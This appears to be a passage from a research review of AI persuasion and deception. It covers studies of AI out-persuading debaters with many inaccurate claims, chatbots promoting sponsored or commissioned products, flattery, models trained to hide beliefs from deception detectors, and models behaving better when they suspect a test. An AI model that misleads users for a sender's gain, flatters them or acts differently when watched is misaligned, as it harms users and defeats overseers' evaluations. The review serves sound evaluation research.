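When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive options, the models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. People who talked to the most persuasive version therefore heard about 15.5 accurate claims instead of 4.7, and 6.6 inaccurate ones instead of 0.9. Whether they ended up better informed depends on which claims they believed and remembered, but the experiments measured only their opinions of the policy.

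### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then compared models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments concerned ten UK policy proposals. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

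| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had many advantages, but none of them closed the gap. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

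The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to similar lengths and speeds, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters.

Listeners were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

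In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

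When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that persuasion in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. The small effect in the eight-week field experiment with a stealth chatbot fits that argument. Real attempts are under way. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) cites reports of extremist groups using AI to scale up recruitment, but notes that such examples don't show how well the influence works.

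### Evidence as a route to false beliefs

These results are a problem for the expectation that a rational route leads to true beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by removing one possible cause at a time. In two experiments with 2,193 people, the effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. People therefore seem to respond to evidence, as those who judge influence by its psychological route would hope.

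But people respond to whatever looks like evidence. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. In a conversation of about 14 minutes containing 37 claims, a listener would have to inspect one about every 23 seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues' data can't show whether each claim added a little weight, whether more claims made it more likely that one would appeal to the listener, or whether people took the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Only the last would clearly count as exploiting a mental shortcut.

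Experience corrects the problem only if people find out who was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a model. In one experiment, the model was either right about all of the first four questions or wrong about all of them. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

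| Students who switched to the wrong answer | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| They saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| They did not | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Students did resist falsehoods somewhat when they started out confident. In the first two experiments, they switched to true answers 84% of the time and to false ones 57% of the time on the first question they discussed. There was no such difference on the last question, which they had been unsure about. People usually ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, which is when these students resisted falsehoods least.

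### Three cases

Three invented cases show how the views come apart when persuasion and truth do.

- **An accurate but one-sided argument.** A campaign's chatbot gives a voter a dozen accurate facts in favour of a carbon tax and none against it. She decides to support the tax.
- **A comforting falsehood.** A man asks a companion chatbot whether his dog suffered before it died. The symptoms he describes suggest that it did, but the chatbot assures him it felt nothing. Users rate such replies highly, and the developer trains the model on those ratings.
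- **A true claim delivered through flattery.** A health assistant tells a man that a changing mole needs a doctor's attention, and adds that someone as observant as he is must have suspected so. It tells everyone this. He is pleased and books an appointment, which also earns the assistant a high rating.

| View | One-sided argument | Comforting falsehood | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence is honest if the receiver gains | Honest if she would still support the tax after hearing the other side | Honest if comfort is the gain, dishonest if accuracy is | Honest |
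| Manipulation is a false belief that pays the sender | Honest, unless the facts together suggest something false | Manipulative | Honest about the mole, manipulative about him if the praise is untrue |
| Honesty requires a cost to cheating | The facts are reliable if opponents would expose errors, but nothing deters omissions | Unreliable, because he is unlikely to find out | The advice is reliable if bad advice would be costly, but the praise is not |
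| Honest influence survives once people understand it | Honest to the extent that her support survives | Manipulative | Honest if he would still see a doctor |
| Manipulation is a bad psychological route | Honest, unless the selection amounts to misrepresentation | Manipulative if it undermines his decisions | Manipulative if the praise moved him and the reason did not |

### What the one-sided argument leaves out

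Showing the voter the other side and asking her again could settle most of the disagreement about the carbon tax case. If she kept her new opinion, the chatbot would pass nearly every test. If she abandoned it, that would suggest the selection of facts had misled her, or at least persuaded her of more than the full evidence would.

Disclosure provides another test, and the results so far are promising. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning roughly halved the effect of AI arguments on contested political questions, but in *Just the Facts*, telling people about the AI's aim did not substantially weaken its case against conspiracy theories. This would make sense if people discount a one-sided case more when the other side has a good case. The two studies used different warnings and subjects, though, so this explanation would need to be confirmed in a single experiment.

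Whether the chatbot should have presented the other side depends on whether its role should be closer to a barrister's or a doctor's. That is a choice of values, which evidence can't settle.

### Whether comfort can make up for a falsehood

People who care about the receiver's interests would disagree about the case of the dog, because some would count the man's relief as a gain and others would count his false belief as a loss. Researchers could find out how long such comfort lasts, and whether bereaved owners who later learn the facts would rather have known them at the start. They could also test whether the falsehood leads to other false beliefs. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who heard the case for one theory came to believe more in others that the model had not discussed, although Costello and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. But even if the comfort lasted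 and the falsehood did no other damage, whether the man was better off knowing the truth would still be a matter of values.

If the companion's developer had never trained it on ratings, the same sentence might have brought the model no benefit, and Kenton and colleagues would call it an error instead of deception. Training records could show whether it was an error or deception, which would help a developer who wanted to stop the behaviour, but the man would believe the same falsehood either way. Skyrms's definition requires the man to lose as well as the sender to gain, which again raises the question of whether a false belief is itself a loss.

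For El-Sayed and colleagues, whether the reply is manipulative depends on whether it undermines a decision. The man may have no decision left to make about this dog, but if he has another dog with the same symptoms, the false reassurance could stop him from calling a vet.

### A good reason and a bad route

The man with the mole has a true belief about it and is better off for having acted on it. The way the assistant got him to the doctor is objectionable only on the view that influence should be judged by its psychological route, and applying that view requires knowing whether the compliment or the medical reason moved him.

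The evidence on flattery is mixed. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion in their experiments, where the model often argued for wrong answers. In *Just the Facts*, larger reductions in conspiracy beliefs were associated with factual argument but not with rapport. Both results are correlations, and flattery is only one way to build rapport.

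A better experiment would give people true or false advice, with or without a compliment. If the compliment increased people's chances of following true and false advice equally, the man would have been lucky that the advice he got was good. Someone who cares only about the man's health could still approve of the compliment, but anyone who thinks people should be able to act for their own reasons could object even if it saved his life.

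### When someone else gains

Unlike these cases, the donations to Save the Children involve another party, the charity. Donors gave up the money that the charity gained, so if we counted only the donor's financial payoff, even a perfectly honest appeal would be harmful. If we went by what people endorse, the answer would depend on whether donors were glad they gave.

Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation on how much they donated. The AI had probably not made people much more generous in general, but that doesn't mean they regretted the first gift. Researchers could ask them whether they did. Even if some donors regretted it, that would not settle how much weight to give the children the money helped.

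## Which criteria can be measured in tests of AI models

Researchers can turn most of the views of honest influence into experiments. The five designs below, all of which already exist in some form, cover four of those views.

| Test | What researchers measure | View it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Advice trial | How much better or worse off people are for acting on the model's advice | Influence is honest if the receiver gains |
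| Stake test | How far a message changes when only the sender's interest changes | Manipulation is a false belief that pays the sender |
| Checking test | How the rate of false claims changes with the chance of a check | Honesty requires a cost to cheating |
| Disclosure test | How much influence remains once people know the method and motive | Honest influence survives once people understand it |
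| Repetition test | Whether people come to rely less on a sender that misleads them | Honest influence survives once people understand it |

On the remaining view, manipulation means influencing people through a bad psychological route. Researchers test for this by counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies, as the DeepMind team did in its 2026 study.

### Advice trials

An ideal trial would randomly assign people to follow a model's advice, to read it and ignore it, or never to see it. Comparing the first two groups would measure the value of following the advice, and comparing the last two would show whether just reading it affects people, for instance by worrying them. Researchers would score outcomes separately for users who might do worse than average, such as people who are lonely or in debt.

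Researchers cannot make people follow advice about their careers or relationships, and in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, participants chose whether to follow it. People who followed the model's personal advice improved more than people who didn't, but so did people in the control group who followed suggestions about their hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better, so comparing followers with non-followers could credit the model with improvements it did not cause.

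A common remedy is to randomise something that encourages people to follow the advice, then divide its effect on the outcome by its effect on following. This works only if the encouragement affects the outcome solely by getting people to follow the advice. In the same trial, giving GPT-4o personal information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised later well-being by 0.05 on the study's scale. Dividing 0.05 by 0.041 gives a gain of about 1.2 for each extra person who followed the advice. That is about ten times the 0.11 difference between followers and non-followers, so personalisation probably helped people in other ways too. A reminder to try the advice might come closer to meeting the condition.

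The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues avoids much of this difficulty. It included a group with no adviser, randomised which fund the chatbot promoted, and recorded a single paid choice in which one option was always better. Few real decisions are as easy to score. The groups with and without advice also took part on different days, so only the comparison between good and bad advice was randomised. When the researchers asked the model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly in 99% of 1,000 trials, so its bad recommendations were not simply mistakes.

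### How many people a trial needs

For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level requires

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people per group and *d* is the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect (*d*) | Example | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One openly persuasive conversation about basic income | about 120 |
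| 0.2 | What researchers conventionally call a small effect | about 390 |
| 0.034 | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | about 13,600 |

Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If the correlation between their first and last answers is *r*, the number needed falls to 1 − *r*² of the original. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 13,600 to about 2,600. This is probably how Velez and colleagues could detect such a small effect with 3,160 people in three groups.

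Measuring effects on subgroups requires even larger trials. If one user in ten is vulnerable, a trial that recruits from the general public needs about 3,900 people per group to include 390 vulnerable ones. To show that advice affects vulnerable users differently from others, by 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need about 785 people in each of four groups: vulnerable and other users, with and without the advice. A trial that reports no harm to a small subgroup may have included too few people from that subgroup to detect it.

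### Stake tests

A stake test gives a model the same facts and request many times, changing only what the model, its operator or its developer stands to gain. The first stage needs no human participants.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for boots for short walks on good paths. The shop sells a light pair for $90 and a mountain pair for $140, and the light pair suits her better. In one version of the assistant's instructions, the shop earns no extra commission on the mountain pair, and in another it earns an extra $30.

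If the assistant recommends the mountain pair more often in the second version, the cause could be innocent. A large commission may make the product seem important, or suggest that it is of higher quality. The researchers therefore repeat both versions with the commission going to a company that has no connection with the shop. They run each of the four versions 400 times, with these invented results:

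| Who receives the commission | Recommends mountain pair, commission $0 | Recommends mountain pair, commission $30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| An unconnected company | 20% | 24% | +4 points |

The effect of the shop's own interest is 15 − 4 = 11 percentage points. With 400 conversations per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 19 points, and 1,600 per version would halve its width. The researchers could also raise the commission in steps. A steady rise in bad recommendations would then be one of the marks of strategic deception that *AI Deception* lists.

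In the second stage, the researchers measure how the messages affect customers. Suppose that recommending the mountain pair instead of the light pair leads 60 of every 100 customers to buy the mountain pair when they otherwise would not have. The 11 extra recommendations per 100 conversations then lead to 6.6 extra sales. The shop gains 6.6 × $30 = $198, and its customers spend an extra 6.6 × $50 = $330 on boots that suit them less well. The researchers also have to ask customers which pair is better for short walks. If customers wrongly answer "the mountain pair", the message meets Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception, and also Skyrms's, because the customers lose. If they know the light pair is better but like the look of the mountain pair, the message meets neither definition.

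In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) ran the first stage of such a test on eight models. Each model advised an invented company on whether to cut spending on research or marketing, which would raise current profit but lower later profit. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target. So and Imas varied whether the company was already on course to reach it, and whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

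When the bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an additional 8.1% of the budget, compared with an additional 4.3% for models that reported to the auditor. The 3.8-point difference was statistically borderline, but comparing the chief executive's models with those that reported to either the board or the auditor gave a clearer difference of 4.2 points. The effect disappeared for a purchase that could not affect the bonus. In a follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, the additional cut was 12.2 points when the chief executive would get the bonus and 4.2 points when another executive would.

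The chief executive both reads this advice and profits from it, so the test is better evidence of partiality than of a model misleading its reader. The averages are also weak evidence about models in general. Three of the eight models showed no significant positive effect, and So and Imas had used pilot tests to pick some models they expected to respond strongly and some they expected to respond weakly.

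Researchers can't vary who built a model, but they can compare developers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Because the stories about one company may be milder than those about another, the test is whether a model is more favorable to its maker than other companies' models are. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favorable to their makers, but there was no such evidence for Alibaba, Meta or Google. Finke and Casper can't tell whether the four companies intended this. A functional definition doesn't require proof of intent, since the company benefits either way, but it does require evidence that readers come away with a false belief.

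Stake tests are easy to get wrong. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) compared a sales message by a model that knew about a travel agency's commission with a plain factual template about the same trip. Simulated travellers accepted the trip 7.7 percentage points more often after the sales message. But the two messages differed in style as well as motive, so ordinary salesmanship could explain part of the gap. A better test would have the same model write both messages, but tell it about the commission for only one of them.

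Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated an earlier test in which models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. They found three unnoticed software errors, each of which had changed a result by tens of percentage points. Sponsored recommendations by ten open models also fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. If a test uses only one wording, the choice of wording could therefore determine whether a model looks safe or dangerous.

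### Checking tests

In a checking test, researchers tell a model how likely it is that someone will verify its claims, then count its false statements at each level. In the earlier game with strong and weak senders, lying was worthwhile only when the chance of being caught was below 25%. With the same payoffs, a model that weighs the consequences should lie below that level and stop above it, while one that lies from habit should lie at every level. A model that never lies would be the best result for users, but its honesty would not depend on a penalty for lying, at least within the test.

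Hasani Balyani and colleagues cover the case where no check is possible, and Mahmud and colleagues cover the case where a receiver can pay for a few checks. The second study's scoring is worth keeping because it separates false statements about checkable facts, false statements about uncheckable facts, and omissions. Without these separate scores, a model that responds to checks by leaving things out would seem to have become honest. The next step would be to raise the chance of a check gradually, which neither experiment did.

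The main weakness is that the penalty is only a sentence in a prompt. A model may not believe it, or may take any mention of checking as a hint that it should be truthful. A useful control would be to tell the model that its claims will be checked only after the scores are final, when the check can't change them. If false claims fell just as much, the hint rather than the penalty would explain the drop.

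### Disclosure tests

A disclosure test compares a message's influence on people who know its method and motive with its influence on people who don't. The share that survives is

*R* = effect with disclosure / effect without disclosure

Telling people only that an AI wrote the message made little difference in the labelling experiments, so a useful disclosure has to reveal the sender's aim. Three experiments that disclosed the aim gave very different values of *R*.

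| Subject | What people learned | Effect without disclosure, in points | Effect with disclosure, in points | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political questions | A model may present only one side to persuade them | 8.4 | 4.4 | 0.52 |
| Sponsored books | The chatbot would promote some books, which carried a label | 38.8 | 33.1 | 0.85 |
| Investment funds | A bank would earn a bonus depending on their choice | 52.8 | 54.8 | 1.04 |

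The political result comes from Orchinik and Rand. The book result comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, who had 2,012 people choose an ebook to keep. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average as good as the others. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when they used an ordinary search page, and 61.2% of the time when they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books. When people using that chatbot had seen a warning and labels, they still chose a sponsored book 55.5% of the time.

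An *R* close to 1 may mean that people found the reasons good even when they knew the motive, or that they took no notice of the disclosure. The second explanation is plausible for the books, because even with labels on the screen, people scored only 35% on a measure of how accurately they could name the promoted books afterwards. A disclosure test therefore has to check that people understood what they were told.

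A low *R* is also ambiguous, since a warning can make people distrust good advice as well as bad. The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues can separate these effects because some people received good advice and others bad. After good advice, 90.0% of people who knew about the bank's interest chose the better fund, compared with 87.2% of those who did not. After bad advice, the shares were 35.2% and 34.4%. Neither difference was significant, so the disclosure did not measurably help people tell good advice from bad. However, people learned only that the bonus depended on their choice, not which fund would trigger it. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could also have missed an improvement of several points.

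Researchers can also disclose the influence afterwards and let people choose again. Salvi and colleagues offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, then revealed which books the chatbot had promoted and repeated the offer. Before the disclosure, 30% to 39% of each group had kept the book. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, including the group that had seen labels throughout. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. Some of the others may have given up a book they would have enjoyed, out of annoyance.

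### Repetition tests

A repetition test measures whether people learn to discount a misleading sender. Researchers could randomly assign people to an adviser that is right either 90% or 50% of the time, and record how often they follow it in each of ten rounds. If people learn, the gap between the groups should widen. The experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues used a similar design, and its results depended on whether students saw the correct answers. Researchers therefore need to provide about as much feedback as users get in real life, which may be almost none for medical or political questions.

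An influence can also fade without anyone learning to resist it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked repeatedly with versions of a model that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking version made people feel better during the conversations, but this benefit shrank by about 0.12 percentage points per session, and their well-being showed no lasting improvement. The paper compares the decline to the way people get used to other pleasures.

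To tell boredom from resistance, researchers could end the study by introducing a new companion that uses the same methods. People who were only bored with the old companion might respond to the new one as warmly as they first did to the old one, while people who had learned to recognise the methods should be more guarded from the start.

### Whose gain counts

Most stake tests tell the model who will gain, so they measure how it responds to an interest described in the prompt, which may differ from anything its training rewarded. Developers could better measure what training rewards by scoring honest and misleading replies with the reward model they use in training, as Velez and colleagues did for stealth and overt persuasion.

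*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) looks instead for the conflict of interest in the developer. A developer that profits from engagement and controls the features that affect users has such a conflict wherever engagement and user welfare diverge, even if no harm results. Correcting one bad behaviour doesn't remove the conflict, which may influence the developer's next decision. The paper therefore recommends independent review of how companies train and evaluate their models. For the same reason, a stake test should be repeated whenever the developer retrains the model.

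### Questions with no agreed answer

No one can score a model's accuracy when a user asks whether to report a colleague's mistake. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, instead measured whose opinion the advice followed. They forced six models to take a side on each of 220 contested questions, then asked for advice as a user who leaned one way and as a user who leaned the other. Judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own side. If *s*₁ is the score when the user agrees with the model and *s*₂ the score when the user disagrees, then

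influence of the model's opinion = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

influence of the user's opinion = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2

Scores of +3 and +1 give 2 for the effect of the model's opinion and 1 for the effect of the user's, so the model's opinion affects the advice more. Scores of +4 and −4 give 0 and 4, so the model echoes what the user already thinks.

When users presented a question as a hypothetical, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly if the user leaned against the model's side, compared with 16% if the user leaned towards it. Of the replies that criticised a user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so a test made up only of requests for arguments would not have detected this behaviour.

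Forcing a model to take a side can make a weak preference look like a firm opinion. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies on public policy. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%, so Muse had far more to disclose. Advice that is strongly influenced by the model's opinion isn't necessarily bad, since a good adviser may also keep the same view whatever the client believes.

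### Simulated people

Human trials are slow, so researchers often use a language model in place of human readers. Their results then depend on which model they choose. Liu's figure of 7.7 points came from a simulated reader based on Qwen. The same comparison gave 3.5 points with a smaller Llama model, and it is not yet known whether either simulated reader resembles real travellers.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to make simulated readers more controllable. They turned historical criminal trials at London's Old Bailey into games in which a prosecutor reveals evidence and a model, playing the court, decides whether to convict. They gave the model an equation for changing its mind. One of these, known as Grether's model, can be written as

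new odds of guilt = (old odds)^*α* × (strength of evidence)^*β*

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if the defendant were innocent. When *α* and *β* are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Suppose the court starts with a 20% belief in guilt, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears evidence of strength 8. Bayes' rule raises the belief to 67%. A court that underreacts to evidence, with *β* = 0.5, reaches 41%. If the court instead gives too little weight to its earlier belief, with *α* = 0.5, it reaches 80%.

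Large models followed such equations fairly well, but small ones often failed to. The order of the evidence affected every model's verdicts, even when the prompt told the model to follow Bayes' rule. The stronger models matched real judges' verdicts roughly 5% to 9% better when given equations fitted to those verdicts than when given descriptions of a judge's character.

Simulated readers of this kind could show whether a sales message misleads people who underreact to evidence, people who overreact, or both, but not how many real customers belong to each group. They are most useful for choosing which messages to test on people.

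### The difficulty of labelling deception

Some researchers hope to detect deception directly from a model's text or internal activity. To evaluate a detector, they need examples known to be deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

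Examples from animals show why intent to deceive is hard to measure. A stick insect deceives by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs the toilet. A single observation can't show which explanation is right, but it would help to see whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical.

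A language model that researchers tell to act as a liar may be playing a part without aiming to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a statement that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere. Smith and colleagues considered producing clear examples by training models to lie, but expected the same doubts to arise.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that those doubts were justified. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed anything other than what they said. They then trained 13 models to express a hidden belief in their written reasoning, such as that the user was a woman, and deny it in their answers. Three detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is chance. The same detectors had scored between 0.81 and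 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

Judges that look for manipulation in ordinary replies have a different problem, which is that manipulation may be rare. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested language models as judges of ten kinds of covert influence. When GPT-4.1 knew which kind to look for, it caught 88% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. If half of all replies are manipulative, about 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% are, the share of correct alarms is

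(0.88 × 0.01) / (0.88 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

Such a judge is of little use for flagging individual replies, but it can still work in a stake test. If it makes errors at the same rates with and without the stake, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.88 − 0.10, so a real rise of 10 points appears as 7.8. Srivastav and colleagues also note that nobody has defined what a chatbot free of manipulation would look like. A stake test doesn't need that definition, because it compares the same model's behavior with and without the stake.

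A stake test also doesn't need to show that a model lied on purpose, since a learned habit of praising the more expensive boots misleads customers just as much. To find out whether the model has an aim, researchers could tell it that the customer has already paid and can't return the boots. A model acting out of habit would probably keep praising them, but a model trying to make a sale would have no reason to.

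### Models that suspect a test, and people who take part in one

A model may behave better when it suspects a test. Smith and colleagues describe a system that pretends to be helpful until it is deployed, and Cooney and colleagues list awareness of testing as a challenge in establishing what a model believes. A prompt that places a bonus beside a tempting decision, as So and Imas's did, is easy to recognise as a test. A suspicious model might ignore the bonus in every version of the prompt, so the measured effect would be zero. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a null one. A test would be harder to recognise if it used real conversations with a single line changed.

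Researchers who run human trials must decide how much harm they may risk. Salvi and colleagues kept the stakes low, with an ebook and a dollar, and told all participants afterwards what had happened. Luettgau and colleagues screened every reply before participants saw it. On later review, they judged 0.09% of replies potentially harmful. Without screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one such reply. Screening was the right precaution, but it removed the messages most needed for a study of harm. Luettgau and colleagues also thought it would be ethically very difficult to vary how serious people's problems were. To study serious harms, researchers will probably have to rely on stake tests without human readers and on records of what happened to actual users.

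### Which criteria are ready to use

The ranking below depends on whether researchers can run each test on a new model now and whether the result would mean what it appears to mean.

| Rank | Criterion | What researchers can do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false belief that pays the sender | Vary the stake over thousands of conversations | Evidence that readers end up with a false belief |
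| 2 | Gain to the receiver | Run trials in which one option is clearly better | Contested questions, rare harms and vulnerable users |
| 3 | Survival under disclosure | Compare influence with and without a warning | A way to separate good judgement from general distrust |
| 4 | A cost to cheating | Vary checks in games between models | Penalties that a model has reason to believe in |
| 5 | A bad psychological route | Count tactics in a model's replies | Agreement on what counts, and a reliable link to influence |
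| 6 | Evolutionary stability | Let one side adapt while the other stays fixed | A test in which both sides adapt |

Sender benefit ranks first because the test is cheap, doesn't require agreement about the right answer and can isolate a cause. The receiver's gain matters more to most users, but measuring it requires human trials and an outcome that researchers can score. Disclosure ranks above what a sender loses by cheating because researchers have already tested disclosure on thousands of people, while the experiments on checking have mostly involved models talking to models. Counting tactics is easy, but the DeepMind study left doubts about both the counts and their link to influence.

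Evolutionary stability comes last because it is a property of a whole population. To test it, researchers would have to let many senders and receivers adapt to each other, introduce a rare new strategy and see whether it spread. They can make the senders adapt by retraining models. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to persuade simulated courts, and training against a mixture of courts produced belief changes 2.5% to 12% larger than training only against courts that followed Bayes' rule. But the researchers chose the rules the courts followed, so a strategy that was stable against these courts might fail against people, who can invent new defences.

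People adapt over months or years, partly through friends, schools and the news, so a developer may replace a model before people have finished adapting to it. Tests can stand in for observing this process, but each covers only part of it. Repetition tests let people learn how to respond to a model that doesn't change. Retraining lets the model adapt, but only to people whose responses are fixed. Disclosure tests estimate how people would respond if they were informed, but not whether they would become informed.
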